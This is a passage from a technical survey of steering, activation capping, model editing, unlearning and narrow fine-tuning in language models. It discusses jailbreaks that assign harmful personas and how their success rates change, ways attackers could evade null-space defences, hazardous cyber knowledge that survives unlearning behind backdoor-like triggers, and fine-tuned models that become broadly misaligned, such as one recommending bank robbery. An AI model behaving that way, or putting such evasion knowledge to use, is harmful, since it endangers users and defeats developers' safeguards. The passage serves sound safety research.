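This greatly improves safety with very little loss, and it covers all the types of specificity that Goyal and Daumé distinguish. The weakest result was on Llama, which refused only 63% of requests written in a cipher. Sheng and colleagues built all the attacks from 100 harmful questions and say that the method's effect on larger models and reasoning models is unknown. An attacker who knew about the projection could also search for wording that keeps a harmful request within the directions that ordinary prompts use.

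AlphaSteer did less well when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used it against toxic language. On Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered the toxicity score from 29.4 to 16.3, while plain CAA reached 14.2. They point out that the method has many parameters to fit. This seems a reasonable explanation, since $\Delta$ has about 12.8 million entries at each layer of this model and their comparison was designed for very small sets of examples. A developer therefore needs a large and varied collection of ordinary prompts before relying on the null space.

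### Rotating instead of adding

The methods so far decide whether to push, but a push that does happen can still be too large. One way to limit it is to rotate the activation towards the target direction without changing its length. If $d$ is the target direction, with length one, and $u$ is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to $d$, an activation of length one becomes

$$x = c\,d + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u.$$

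The developer chooses $c$, the cosine between the new activation and the target. At $c = 0.6$, the component perpendicular to the target is 0.8 of the new activation's length. Multiplying the unit vector $x$ by the original activation's length then restores the scale.

Preserving an activation's length by rotating it has a limited benefit. In the earlier rescaling example, the added vector stretched the activation from length 10 to 14.1 and gave it a cosine of 0.71 to the target. Rotating the activation to the same cosine gives the same direction but keeps the length at 10, and after rescaling the next layer would receive the same input either way. The length matters because each later layer adds its own output to the residual stream, and an output of a given size has a smaller relative effect on a stream of length 14.1. Rotation also brings every activation to the chosen angle, whereas a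 fixed vector turns short activations further than long ones.

Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations only within a fixed plane, which contains the steering vector and the main axis of variation among the steering vectors from different layers. Everything outside the plane stays the same, which seems like good protection for other behaviours. Vu and Nguyen reported robust control over refusal in several model families, with general language ability preserved.

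Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, agree about general ability but not about control. They steered four chat models to comply with harmful requests and measured how often the models complied. On Gemma-2-9B, Angular Steering maintained accuracy but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Simple addition succeeded 30–40% of the time, but performance on other tasks fell by 10–20%.

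They attribute the problem to the fixed plane. If only 0.3 of an activation's length lies in the plane, no rotation within it can raise the cosine with the target above 0.3, even if a developer needs 0.6. How much this limit matters depends on the model and on how much of each activation lies in the plane, so it doesn't refute the earlier results on other models. Both groups were testing their own methods, and an independent comparison would be more convincing than either group's results.

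### Choosing the least disruptive activation

The alternative that Nguyen and colleagues propose, COAST, keeps both the length and the chosen cosine but allows the activation to leave the plane. Many activations satisfy those two conditions, and COAST looks for the one that minimises

$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h).$$

If $\Sigma$ is the average of $ff^\top$ over the directions $f$ of all other concepts, this expression is the average squared change in their readings. Nobody has a list of all concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues use the average of $hh^\top$ over the model's activations on ordinary text. The expression is then larger for changes along directions that the model uses heavily. SPLIT protects other abilities while training the vector, whereas COAST takes the vector as given.

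For example, suppose $h = (0, 1, 0)$, the target direction is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the required cosine is 0.6. Rotation gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. If the only other concept that matters has the direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, rotation raises its reading from 0 to 0.36. The activation $(0.6, 0.66, -0.45)$ has the same length and the same cosine with the target, but keeps the other concept's reading at 0.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their search method, COAST, with infinitely small steps, reaches the best possible activation. In practice, COAST takes a limited number of finite steps and slows the model by 0.9–4.0%. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20% better with COAST than with simple addition.

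But nearly all of this improvement seems to come from rotation. Averaged over steering angles, COAST's accuracy was within 0.33 percentage points of plain rotation's on all four models, and its steering success was 2.1 points higher on Llama-3.2-3B, within half a point on two models, and 0.7 points lower on Qwen-2.5-14B. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their search sometimes took steps that were too large. It may also be that overlap with heavily used directions, as $\Sigma$ measures it, isn't what causes most of the damage.

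The reported correlation between measured collateral damage and accuracy was stronger than -0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the data points are different methods at different strengths, and stronger steering both increases the damage score and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of the change would probably correlate well with accuracy.

COAST protects against overlap, but if unfamiliar activations cause the harm, as Xu and colleagues proposed, it could make the harm worse. In the example, COAST moves the activation by 0.82, while rotation moves it by 0.63. COAST moves it further because it favors directions that the model seldom uses, where it penalizes changes less. Ordinary activations vary little in those directions, so the result may be further from what later layers normally receive. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's formula also predicts that this kind of steering is easier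 to detect.

### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Another option is to change the activation only when it goes outside a normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a chatbot's character. Training teaches a language model to answer as a helpful assistant, but the model can still play many other characters, including some that will help with crimes.

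The researchers gave three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, system prompts for 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector. These vectors varied most along an axis from roles like evaluator and consultant to roles like bard and ghost. The models' ordinary answers lay almost at the consultant end.

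The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the mean activation on ordinary answers minus the mean of the vectors for roles that the model fully adopted. Persona vectors are also differences of means, but each represents a single trait rather than a whole character. The paper recommends this definition over using the main axis of variation, which might capture something else in another model.

Readings along the axis fell in some ordinary conversations as well as under jailbreaks. In simulated chats, the models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. A low reading after the opening turn was associated with more harmful answers to the next question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The link is only moderate because a role can be far from the assistant and still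 be harmless. For example, the angel and demon roles had similar readings, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

The vector $v$ is the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the reading and $\tau$ is the lowest reading allowed. Suppose $v$ has length one and $\tau$ is 5. An activation with a reading of 7 is unchanged, because the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0. If the reading is 3, the minimum of -2 and 0 is -2, so the formula adds $2v$ and the reading becomes 5.

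Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some settings raised a few of them slightly.

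Even after a 60% reduction, many of these jailbreaks would still work. They originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and a success rate of 80% before capping would fall to about 32%. Lu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the layers and the cap using the same tests they report, which tends to overstate the effect.

The cap acts more often in normal use than the formula suggests. The best value of $\tau$ was close to the average reading of the model's ordinary answers, so many of those answers presumably fall slightly below it and get a small push. In Herbster and colleagues' work, the model lost some general ability when a similar threshold caught too many ordinary prompts. The four tests here showed no such loss, but none of them measures fiction or role-play, where the model is meant to leave the assistant character. Lu and colleagues found that requests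 for a particular author's voice were among the messages that caused drift, so the cap might have a noticeable effect on fiction writing before it has one on mathematics.

They also replayed a few troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. The capped model was more measured and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. But the replay reused the user's original messages, so it can't show how the conversation would have developed if the user had reacted to the new replies.

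### Feedback while the model runs

Capping works like a thermostat. The system measures a quantity, compares it with a limit and corrects it if necessary. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) want to control AI models on this principle, which engineers already use in aircraft and power grids. They argue that reliable behaviour requires observing and correcting the model as it runs, because what counts as safe depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list every combination in advance.

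Their main example of a correction inside the model starts with a sensor, a linear formula $\zeta = W^\top h + b$ that estimates some property of the text, such as how negative it is. The developer sets a permitted range for $\zeta$. While the reading is inside the range, nothing happens. If it goes above the maximum, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back,

$$u = (\zeta_{\max} - \zeta)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2},$$

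and it does the same with the minimum if the reading is too low. With $W = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and a maximum of 3, the activation (1, 0.5) has a reading of 5. The correction is (-0.24, -0.32), and the reading becomes exactly 3. Activation capping is the same rule with only a lower limit and a vector of length one.

In earlier work that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, this rule made Llama-3-8B less negative without making its text less natural. It also slowed a simulated robot without lowering the share of tasks it completed. Each experiment controlled only one property at a time, and neither involved someone trying to defeat the controller.

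The argument for feedback is stronger than the argument against relying on training. A trained model does respond to its context, often including contexts that nobody listed, though training doesn't guarantee this. The developer also fits the feedback sensor in advance, from labelled examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs for the same reason.

The correction guarantees only that the sensor's reading is within the permitted range at the layer where the controller acts. Later layers could still undo the change, and the reading may no longer reflect the model's behaviour. For example, a model whose negativity reading is within range could write something cruel in cheerful words.

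Amo Alonso and Pavone also use the sampling method of Cheng and colleagues to certify what a model can be made to do. They call an outcome unreachable, with a stated confidence, if it never appears in the sample. That label is too strong for safety purposes. If one prompt in a thousand leads to a harmful reply, a sample of 180 random prompts will include no such prompt about 84% of the time, and an attacker will be looking for one.

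Researchers have so far designed and tested each controller separately, and a correction by one changes the input to the others. Control theory has methods for coordinating fast and slow controllers, but nobody has yet applied them to controllers like these. A developer who caps the Assistant Axis, gates a toxicity vector and revises the prompt during a conversation would therefore have to test the combination, even if each part works well alone.

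## Editing facts and removing knowledge in the weights

Steering and capping only work while someone applies them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. A change to the weights stays with the model. Researchers have tried to make two kinds of narrow change to the weights. Model editing gives a model a particular new fact, such as the name of a company's new chief executive. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, such as how to break into a computer network.

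### Writing one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editing method called ROME and used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. False facts are convenient for testing because the model can't have learned them already. After the edit, the model should say that the tower is in Rome however the user words the question. It should also say that the tower is in Italy and direct a traveller from Berlin to Rome to see it. Its answers about the tower's height and the location of the Louvre should stay the same. Other cases have no clear answer. The tower was built for the 1889 world's fair in Paris, and the edit doesn't specify whether the model should now place the fair in Rome too.

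The usual tests cover only part of this, so a model could pass them all and still tell the traveller to go to Paris. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three such tests. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer, generalisation means that it also does so when the question is reworded, and locality means that its answers to unrelated questions don't change.

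ROME works on the MLP block of one layer, which ends with a weight matrix $W$. It treats this matrix as a store of facts. The earlier part of the block turns the activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" into a vector $k$, the key. The matrix turns the key into a value, $Wk$, which the block adds to the residual stream, where later layers can read the city. An optimiser searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". ROME then changes the matrix so that the tower's key $k_*$ produces that value:

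$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, so it measures how strongly other keys point in each direction on average. This change disturbs the values of those keys less, on average, than any other change that gives $k_*$ exactly the value $v_*$.

Suppose keys have two coordinates, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1 because ordinary text uses the first coordinate more heavily. The tower's key is (1, 1), and its value has to change by (0, 2). The edit then also changes the value for the key (1, 0) by (0, 0.4) and the value for (0, 1) by (0, 1.6). Without $C$, both would change by (0, 1). ROME therefore changes the values for common keys less, and those for rare keys more, than an edit without $C$ would. A general knowledge exam would probably not detect the damage to the rare ones.

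MEMIT, by much the same group, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. At one layer it adds

$$\Delta W = R K^\top (C_0 + KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K$ are the new keys, the columns of $R$ are the changes their values need, and $C_0$ is $C$ multiplied by a number that sets how much the old keys count. MEMIT balances the new values against the old ones, so it may not produce the new values exactly. In the example, with $C_0 = C$, it would make 56% of the requested change.

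It is less clear that one layer holds the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues chose the layer by corrupting the model's activations and finding where restoring them best recovered the right answer. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that this tracing was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. ROME may work mainly by adding an answer strong enough to override the old one, which could remain in other layers. That might be one reason a model that has learned to say "Rome" doesn't always infer what follows from it.

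### What repeated edits do to a model

A developer who wants to keep a model up to date needs to make thousands of edits. Gu and colleagues measured how editing affects abilities unrelated to the edited facts. They applied four methods, ROME, MEMIT, KN and MEND, to GPT-2 XL and two early Llama models, and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including school mathematics, summarising, dialogue and judging the sentiment of film reviews.

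Scores on the eight tasks fluctuated and trended downwards as the researchers made more edits one after another. Editing many facts at once also lowered scores in most cases, and larger batches lowered them further. A single edit with KN, which adds scaled word vectors to neurons associated with a fact, brought the first Llama model's scores close to zero on all eight tasks.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested how many edits a model can take before its general abilities decline. On Llama 2 7B, most methods left general ability intact for fewer than 20 edits. With ROME, ability then declined quickly, while with PMET, a relative of MEMIT, it held up after hundreds of edits. The paper is inconsistent about MEND, listing it in one place among the methods that degrade ability and in another among those that best preserve it. After 10,000 consecutive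 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

Instruction-tuned models declined more slowly than base models. In a family of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, ROME did less damage to the larger ones, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT. Li and colleagues also report that editing weakened safety, sometimes after only dozens of edits. Their evidence comes from a multiple-choice test of truthfulness and a test of recognising toxic text, but with many methods the scores were higher after 100 edits. Neither test measures whether a model refuses a dangerous request, so the effect of editing on refusals remains uncertain.

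Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of ability to weight changes that are too large and fit the new facts too closely. The formula helps to explain why the damage accumulates. Each edit slightly changes the matrix's output for every key that overlaps with the new one, including the keys of earlier edits. If each edit changes a matrix by 1% of its size, and the changes are unrelated, 100 edits change it by about 10% and 10,000 by about 100%. If the changes all point the same way, 100 edits change it by 100%.

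Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This preserved over 94% of the editing performance and considerably reduced the side effects.

### PRUNE and AlphaEdit

Later methods limit the accumulated change more directly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, found that repeated editing sharply raises a matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it can stretch a vector. A matrix with a high condition number can turn a small difference in its input into a large difference in its output. Their method, PRUNE, adds up all the edits and finds the directions in which the total change stretches vectors more than the original matrix stretches any vector. It shrinks the change in those directions and leaves the others unchanged. Edited models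 kept more of their general ability, and they also kept most of the edits, since most of a fact's content seems to survive the shrinking.

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the direction of each edit instead of its size. It uses the null-space projection $P$ that AlphaSteer later borrowed for refusals. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect, then $PK_0 = 0$ and

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

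ROME's matrix $C$ discourages edits that disturb heavily used directions, whereas AlphaEdit blocks them. It protects keys estimated from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, along with the keys of earlier edits. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the model's scores on general language tests stayed close to their original level, whereas they fell sharply with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's guarantee has the same gaps as AlphaSteer's, and each new fact leaves less room for later edits.

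### Realistic tests and very large numbers of edits

In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues questioned whether even single edits work as well as the literature suggests. When they tested edited models on ordinary question answering, the success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

Much of the gap came from a practice called teacher forcing. Earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens before it predicted each next one, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the previous ones are correct. It scores 90% with teacher forcing, but when it writes the answer on its own, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Earlier tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid cases where the model went on to contradict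 itself. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made edits one after another, the methods they tested failed badly by 1,000 edits.

Other researchers were reporting far more edits by then. *UltraEdit* (2025) describes a method that made up to a million edits to a model while retaining high accuracy. The headline figures for safe edits rose from dozens to a million in about a year, but they come from different tests. Some of the progress is real, since AlphaEdit and its successors do much less damage than ROME. However, a model can recall a million edited answers in a familiar format without being able to use them in conversation. Developers can probably make a few corrections without much loss of general ability, provided they test the model's free-form answers. The evidence is much weaker for large or frequent updates.

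Gu and colleagues describe memory-based methods, which leave the weights unchanged. These methods store new facts outside the model and look them up when a question needs them. This avoids cumulative damage to the weights, but the system still has to identify which questions each new fact affects.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

ROME's update has the form $\Delta W = v s^\top$, which is equivalent to adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, as described earlier. Here $v$ is the missing part of the value, and the strength depends on how well the current key matches the tower's key. GPT-6 Astra's November 2026 edit, also mentioned earlier, used the same form to change a general habit.

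In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. This small model often gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, this share fell to 33% and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

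Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. The difference between their average activations gave a direction $u$ associated with looping. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of the columns $w_j$ of its last matrix, so Astra changed columns that pointed along $u$:

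$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, a column no longer pushes the model towards looping. At $\alpha = 6$, the setting Astra chose, a column that used to add one unit of $u$ subtracts five instead. Astra applied this edit to 64 columns in each of two layers. In its trials on practice problems, the model scored about 9% unedited, 12.5% after an edit along a random direction, and 55% after an edit with the chosen settings. The improvement evidently depended on the direction of the edit.

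Changing a very small share of the weights was enough here, as it was for the KN edit that ruined Llama. The share of weights a method changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change the model's behaviour, although reports of precise control often quote it.

### Steering by another name

Wang, Hsu and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, identified this edit as context-dependent steering. They improved it by training the vector that sets the steering strength. Astra had built the steering direction from short invented texts, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's own answers. The researchers credit Astra with clever use of known techniques but reject the original description of the edit as "native weight editing".

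The equivalence between changing weights and changing activations extends beyond this case. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, to a first approximation. Small enough changes to weights and activations may therefore have similar side effects.

*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that Astra worked on Qwen by writing Python programs, not by looking at raw numbers, and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the work took 158 turns of conversation and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back.

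Barry found a shorter way to choose the columns. Write the edit as $\Delta W = u c^\top$, where $c$ has one number for each column. At a token with hidden activation $h$, the edit adds $(c\cdot h)\,u$. Barry then solves

$$\min_c \sum_j |c_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad c\cdot h \le -\delta \text{ on looping tokens},\quad |c\cdot h| \le \varepsilon \text{ on productive ones}.$$

The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push elsewhere. Minimising the sum tends to set most of the numbers to zero, so the procedure also selects the columns. No solution met every condition on real tokens, so Barry allowed violations but penalised them.

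The table gives accuracy in Barry's own tests. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions about form, such as a required word count. The last row uses a direction that a simple repetition detector found in Qwen's answers, without help from a language model.

| Set-up | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
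| Barry's method, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Barry's method, detector's direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

### Whether the edit had side effects

The reported results cover only these three benchmarks. The score on IFEval, the only one outside mathematics, also rose, which is limited evidence that the edit preserved generality. But the original model's scores were so low that the tests could hardly have detected a loss. If the edit had made Qwen slightly worse at arithmetic, the much larger gain from finishing its answers would have hidden it. The results don't cover factual knowledge, other languages, refusals of harmful requests, or tasks that require repetition, such as copying out a long table. The edit seems most likely to harm tasks that require repetition, because it pushes the model away from repeating itself.

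Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and didn't add any mathematical ability. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, went from 6.8% to at most 7.7% when Astra tried to improve it. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that Astra had only one attempt at each budget and that more testing didn't always help. Qwen's IFEval score reached 49.0% with 10 runs of the model allowed, 39.9% with 25, and 62.3% with 50. A second attempt at the same budget might have turned out quite differently.

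Maier also notes that the experiment included no comparison with easier ways to stop a model looping, such as changing how it picks the next token. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026), an audit found that configuration changes also recovered much of the performance. A developer who could get most of the gain by changing a setting would have little reason to risk changing the weights.

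### The unlearning objective

ROME replaces one answer with another. Unlearning has a harder target, because a developer who wants a model to know nothing about attacking computer networks can't list every fact it should lose. They collect a forget set $D_f$ of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set $D_r$ of texts on everything else, and continue training. The simplest version is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}\ell_\theta(x)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\ell_\theta(x).$$

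Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the negative log-probability that the model gives to text $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts. The first term keeps the retained texts likely, and the second, which researchers call gradient ascent, makes the texts in the forget set unlikely.

The second term has no lower limit. Reducing an answer's probability from 100% to 1% improves it by 4.6, and reducing the probability from 1% to 0.01% improves it by another 4.6. Training can therefore go on changing the weights long after the model has practically stopped giving the answer, at a growing cost to everything else. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, replaces the term with

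$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before unlearning, $p_\theta$ is the current one and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, the first of those reductions lowers this term by 1.37 and the second by only 0.02, so the pressure fades once the answer is rare.

Neither version covers subjects that lie between the forget set and the retain set. If the forget set describes how attackers get into a network and the retain set consists of general articles, a text on how to detect an intruder belongs to neither. It shares much of its vocabulary and many of its ideas with the forget set, and the objective does not reward the model for keeping that knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises unlearning methods as too coarse to spare related concepts or sometimes even general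 ability. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, that is a failure of both control specificity and general specificity. A developer can add texts on defence to the retain set, but then has to decide for each one whether it would also help an attacker.

The objective also rewards a model for not producing the forgotten texts, whether or not it still contains the knowledge. If suppressing an answer takes a smaller change to the weights than erasing the knowledge behind it, training will probably result in suppression first, especially since the retain set penalises large changes.

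### Hidden or removed

Shone and Dunlap tested published models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* that some unlearned models scored close to 25%, about the level of guessing, on the usual test, which asks the model to pick A, B, C or D for each of the benchmark's 1,987 questions. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

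Multiple-choice tests made the damaged models discussed earlier look better than they were, because choosing an answer is easier than writing one. In this case, they overstated how thoroughly the knowledge had been removed, because training can break the link between a question and the letter of its answer while leaving the model's preference for the right answer in place.

A model that knows little about cybersecurity may still pass the ranking test if the correct answer reads more plausibly than the wrong ones. A comparison with a model that had never seen the material would show how often this happens. The result also doesn't establish that the other nine models lost the knowledge, since they could still hold it in a form the ranking test doesn't detect.

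Shone and Dunlap examined neurons and found two broad ways the knowledge stayed hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity seems to set off a disturbance in the model's computation, much like a backdoor, a behaviour switched on by a particular trigger. In others, the model appears to work out the answer and then suppress it shortly before the output. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test relied on the disturbance.

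This affects specificity as well as safety. A disturbance that responds to a text's subject could easily affect a harmless question about passwords too. It also depends on the model recognising the subject, so, like the gated vectors described earlier, it can fail on inputs unlike those used to build it.

### When a fact really goes

Removing knowledge more thoroughly has a different side effect. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons involved in recalling particular facts. 新智元 reports that for 15 of 18 facts, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the answer. When they did this for the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of saying that it no longer knew.

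The model presumably used the remaining clues, such as the region and the profession, to produce the answer that fitted them best. Deleting a fact may therefore turn a correct answer into a confident false one, unless the developer also trains the model to answer "I don't know". The number of neurons involved makes it harder to delete one fact alone, because some of them will also be used for other facts, as the "John" neuron is.

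### Whether removal lasts

Deeb and Roger tested in 2024 whether unlearning removes information from the weights or only makes it harder to reach. They gave an attacker some of the facts a model was supposed to have lost, then checked whether the attacker could recover other lost facts that nobody could guess from the ones given. According to 新智元, accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model that had lost the facts couldn't have supplied them, so this is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a ranking test.

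*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a January 2026 paper, reviews later results and similarly concludes that current unlearning methods fail after only a little hostile training. It suggests that the way models are organised doesn't allow a capability to be removed cleanly after training.

The difference between hiding knowledge and removing it matters more when users have the weights. If people can reach a chatbot only through a company's website, hiding an answer may be nearly as useful as removing it, because users can't retrain the model, though they can still try unusual prompts. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't stop users from retraining it, so a low score on questions about dangerous knowledge is weak evidence of safety. The developer may do better to keep such knowledge separable from the start of training, as Anthropic has tried to do.

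## Narrow fine-tuning and how far its effects spread

Developers change most behaviours by ordinary fine-tuning rather than by computed edits or unlearning. The training examples don't specify what the model should do in other situations.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on 500 helpful answers about prop knives, fake blood and stage explosions. The developer wants the model to learn to answer questions about stage props. But the model could fit the examples equally well by learning to answer every alarming question, which would spread the change too far, or by learning to recognise the wording of those 500 questions, which wouldn't spread it far enough. The examples fit all three rules, so the result depends on what the model learned earlier and on which rule training reaches most easily.

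### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of fine-tuning whose effects spread too far is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it wasn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Every set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code did. Matching sets of correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways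 to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who checks training data by skimming it. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers in a health advice dataset were wrong, and when three quarters were wrong in a code dataset. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers instead of giving it examples to copy, had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when the scores favoured bad advice.

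Smaller models are affected too, though the rates vary a lot between datasets. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of bad examples and asked it 24 open-ended questions on other subjects. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. This rose to 4% after fine-tuning on insecure code, 20% on medical advice, 25% on legal advice and 26% on security advice.

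The damage is easy to repair once someone has noticed it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then gave it 35 more training steps with four examples of secure code in each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered them to 0.5%, but did less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

### Why training favours the general rule

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such a model in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* and found it surprisingly difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

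Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't train the model to give bad medical advice without also making it broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. General misalignment fell to zero only at a dilution of one to twelve, where the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a direct penalty on changes elsewhere. The researchers wrote parallel examples in other subjects, such as finance, and trained the model to minimise

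$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. The second is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on the other subjects, weighted by $\lambda$. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists, but training doesn't reach it without the second term.

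More worryingly, some models trained with a weaker penalty appeared to have no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned update. The penalty had weakened the general tendency enough to keep it from showing in the models' answers but had not removed it, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have missed it.

Turner and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions of the same kind: single steering vectors, and LoRA updates of rank 1 and rank 32. The general solutions reached a lower loss on the medical examples themselves, and typically with a smaller change to the model. They were also more stable. The researchers replaced each set of trained numbers $x$ with

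$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise perpendicular to $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, 80% of the original remains alongside a good deal of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose faster for the narrow solutions. And when the researchers removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it drifted back to the general solution.

Surprisingly, a generally misaligned model is better at predicting bad *medical* advice than a narrowly misaligned one. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and that training penalises its rare mistakes heavily. For example, if the general model gives each token of bad advice a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. The narrow model might give 0.6 in 95% of cases, but only 0.001 in the other 5%, where it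 fails to recognise the subject. Its average probability would be higher, at 0.57, but its loss would also be higher, at 0.83, because log loss rises steeply as the probability approaches zero.

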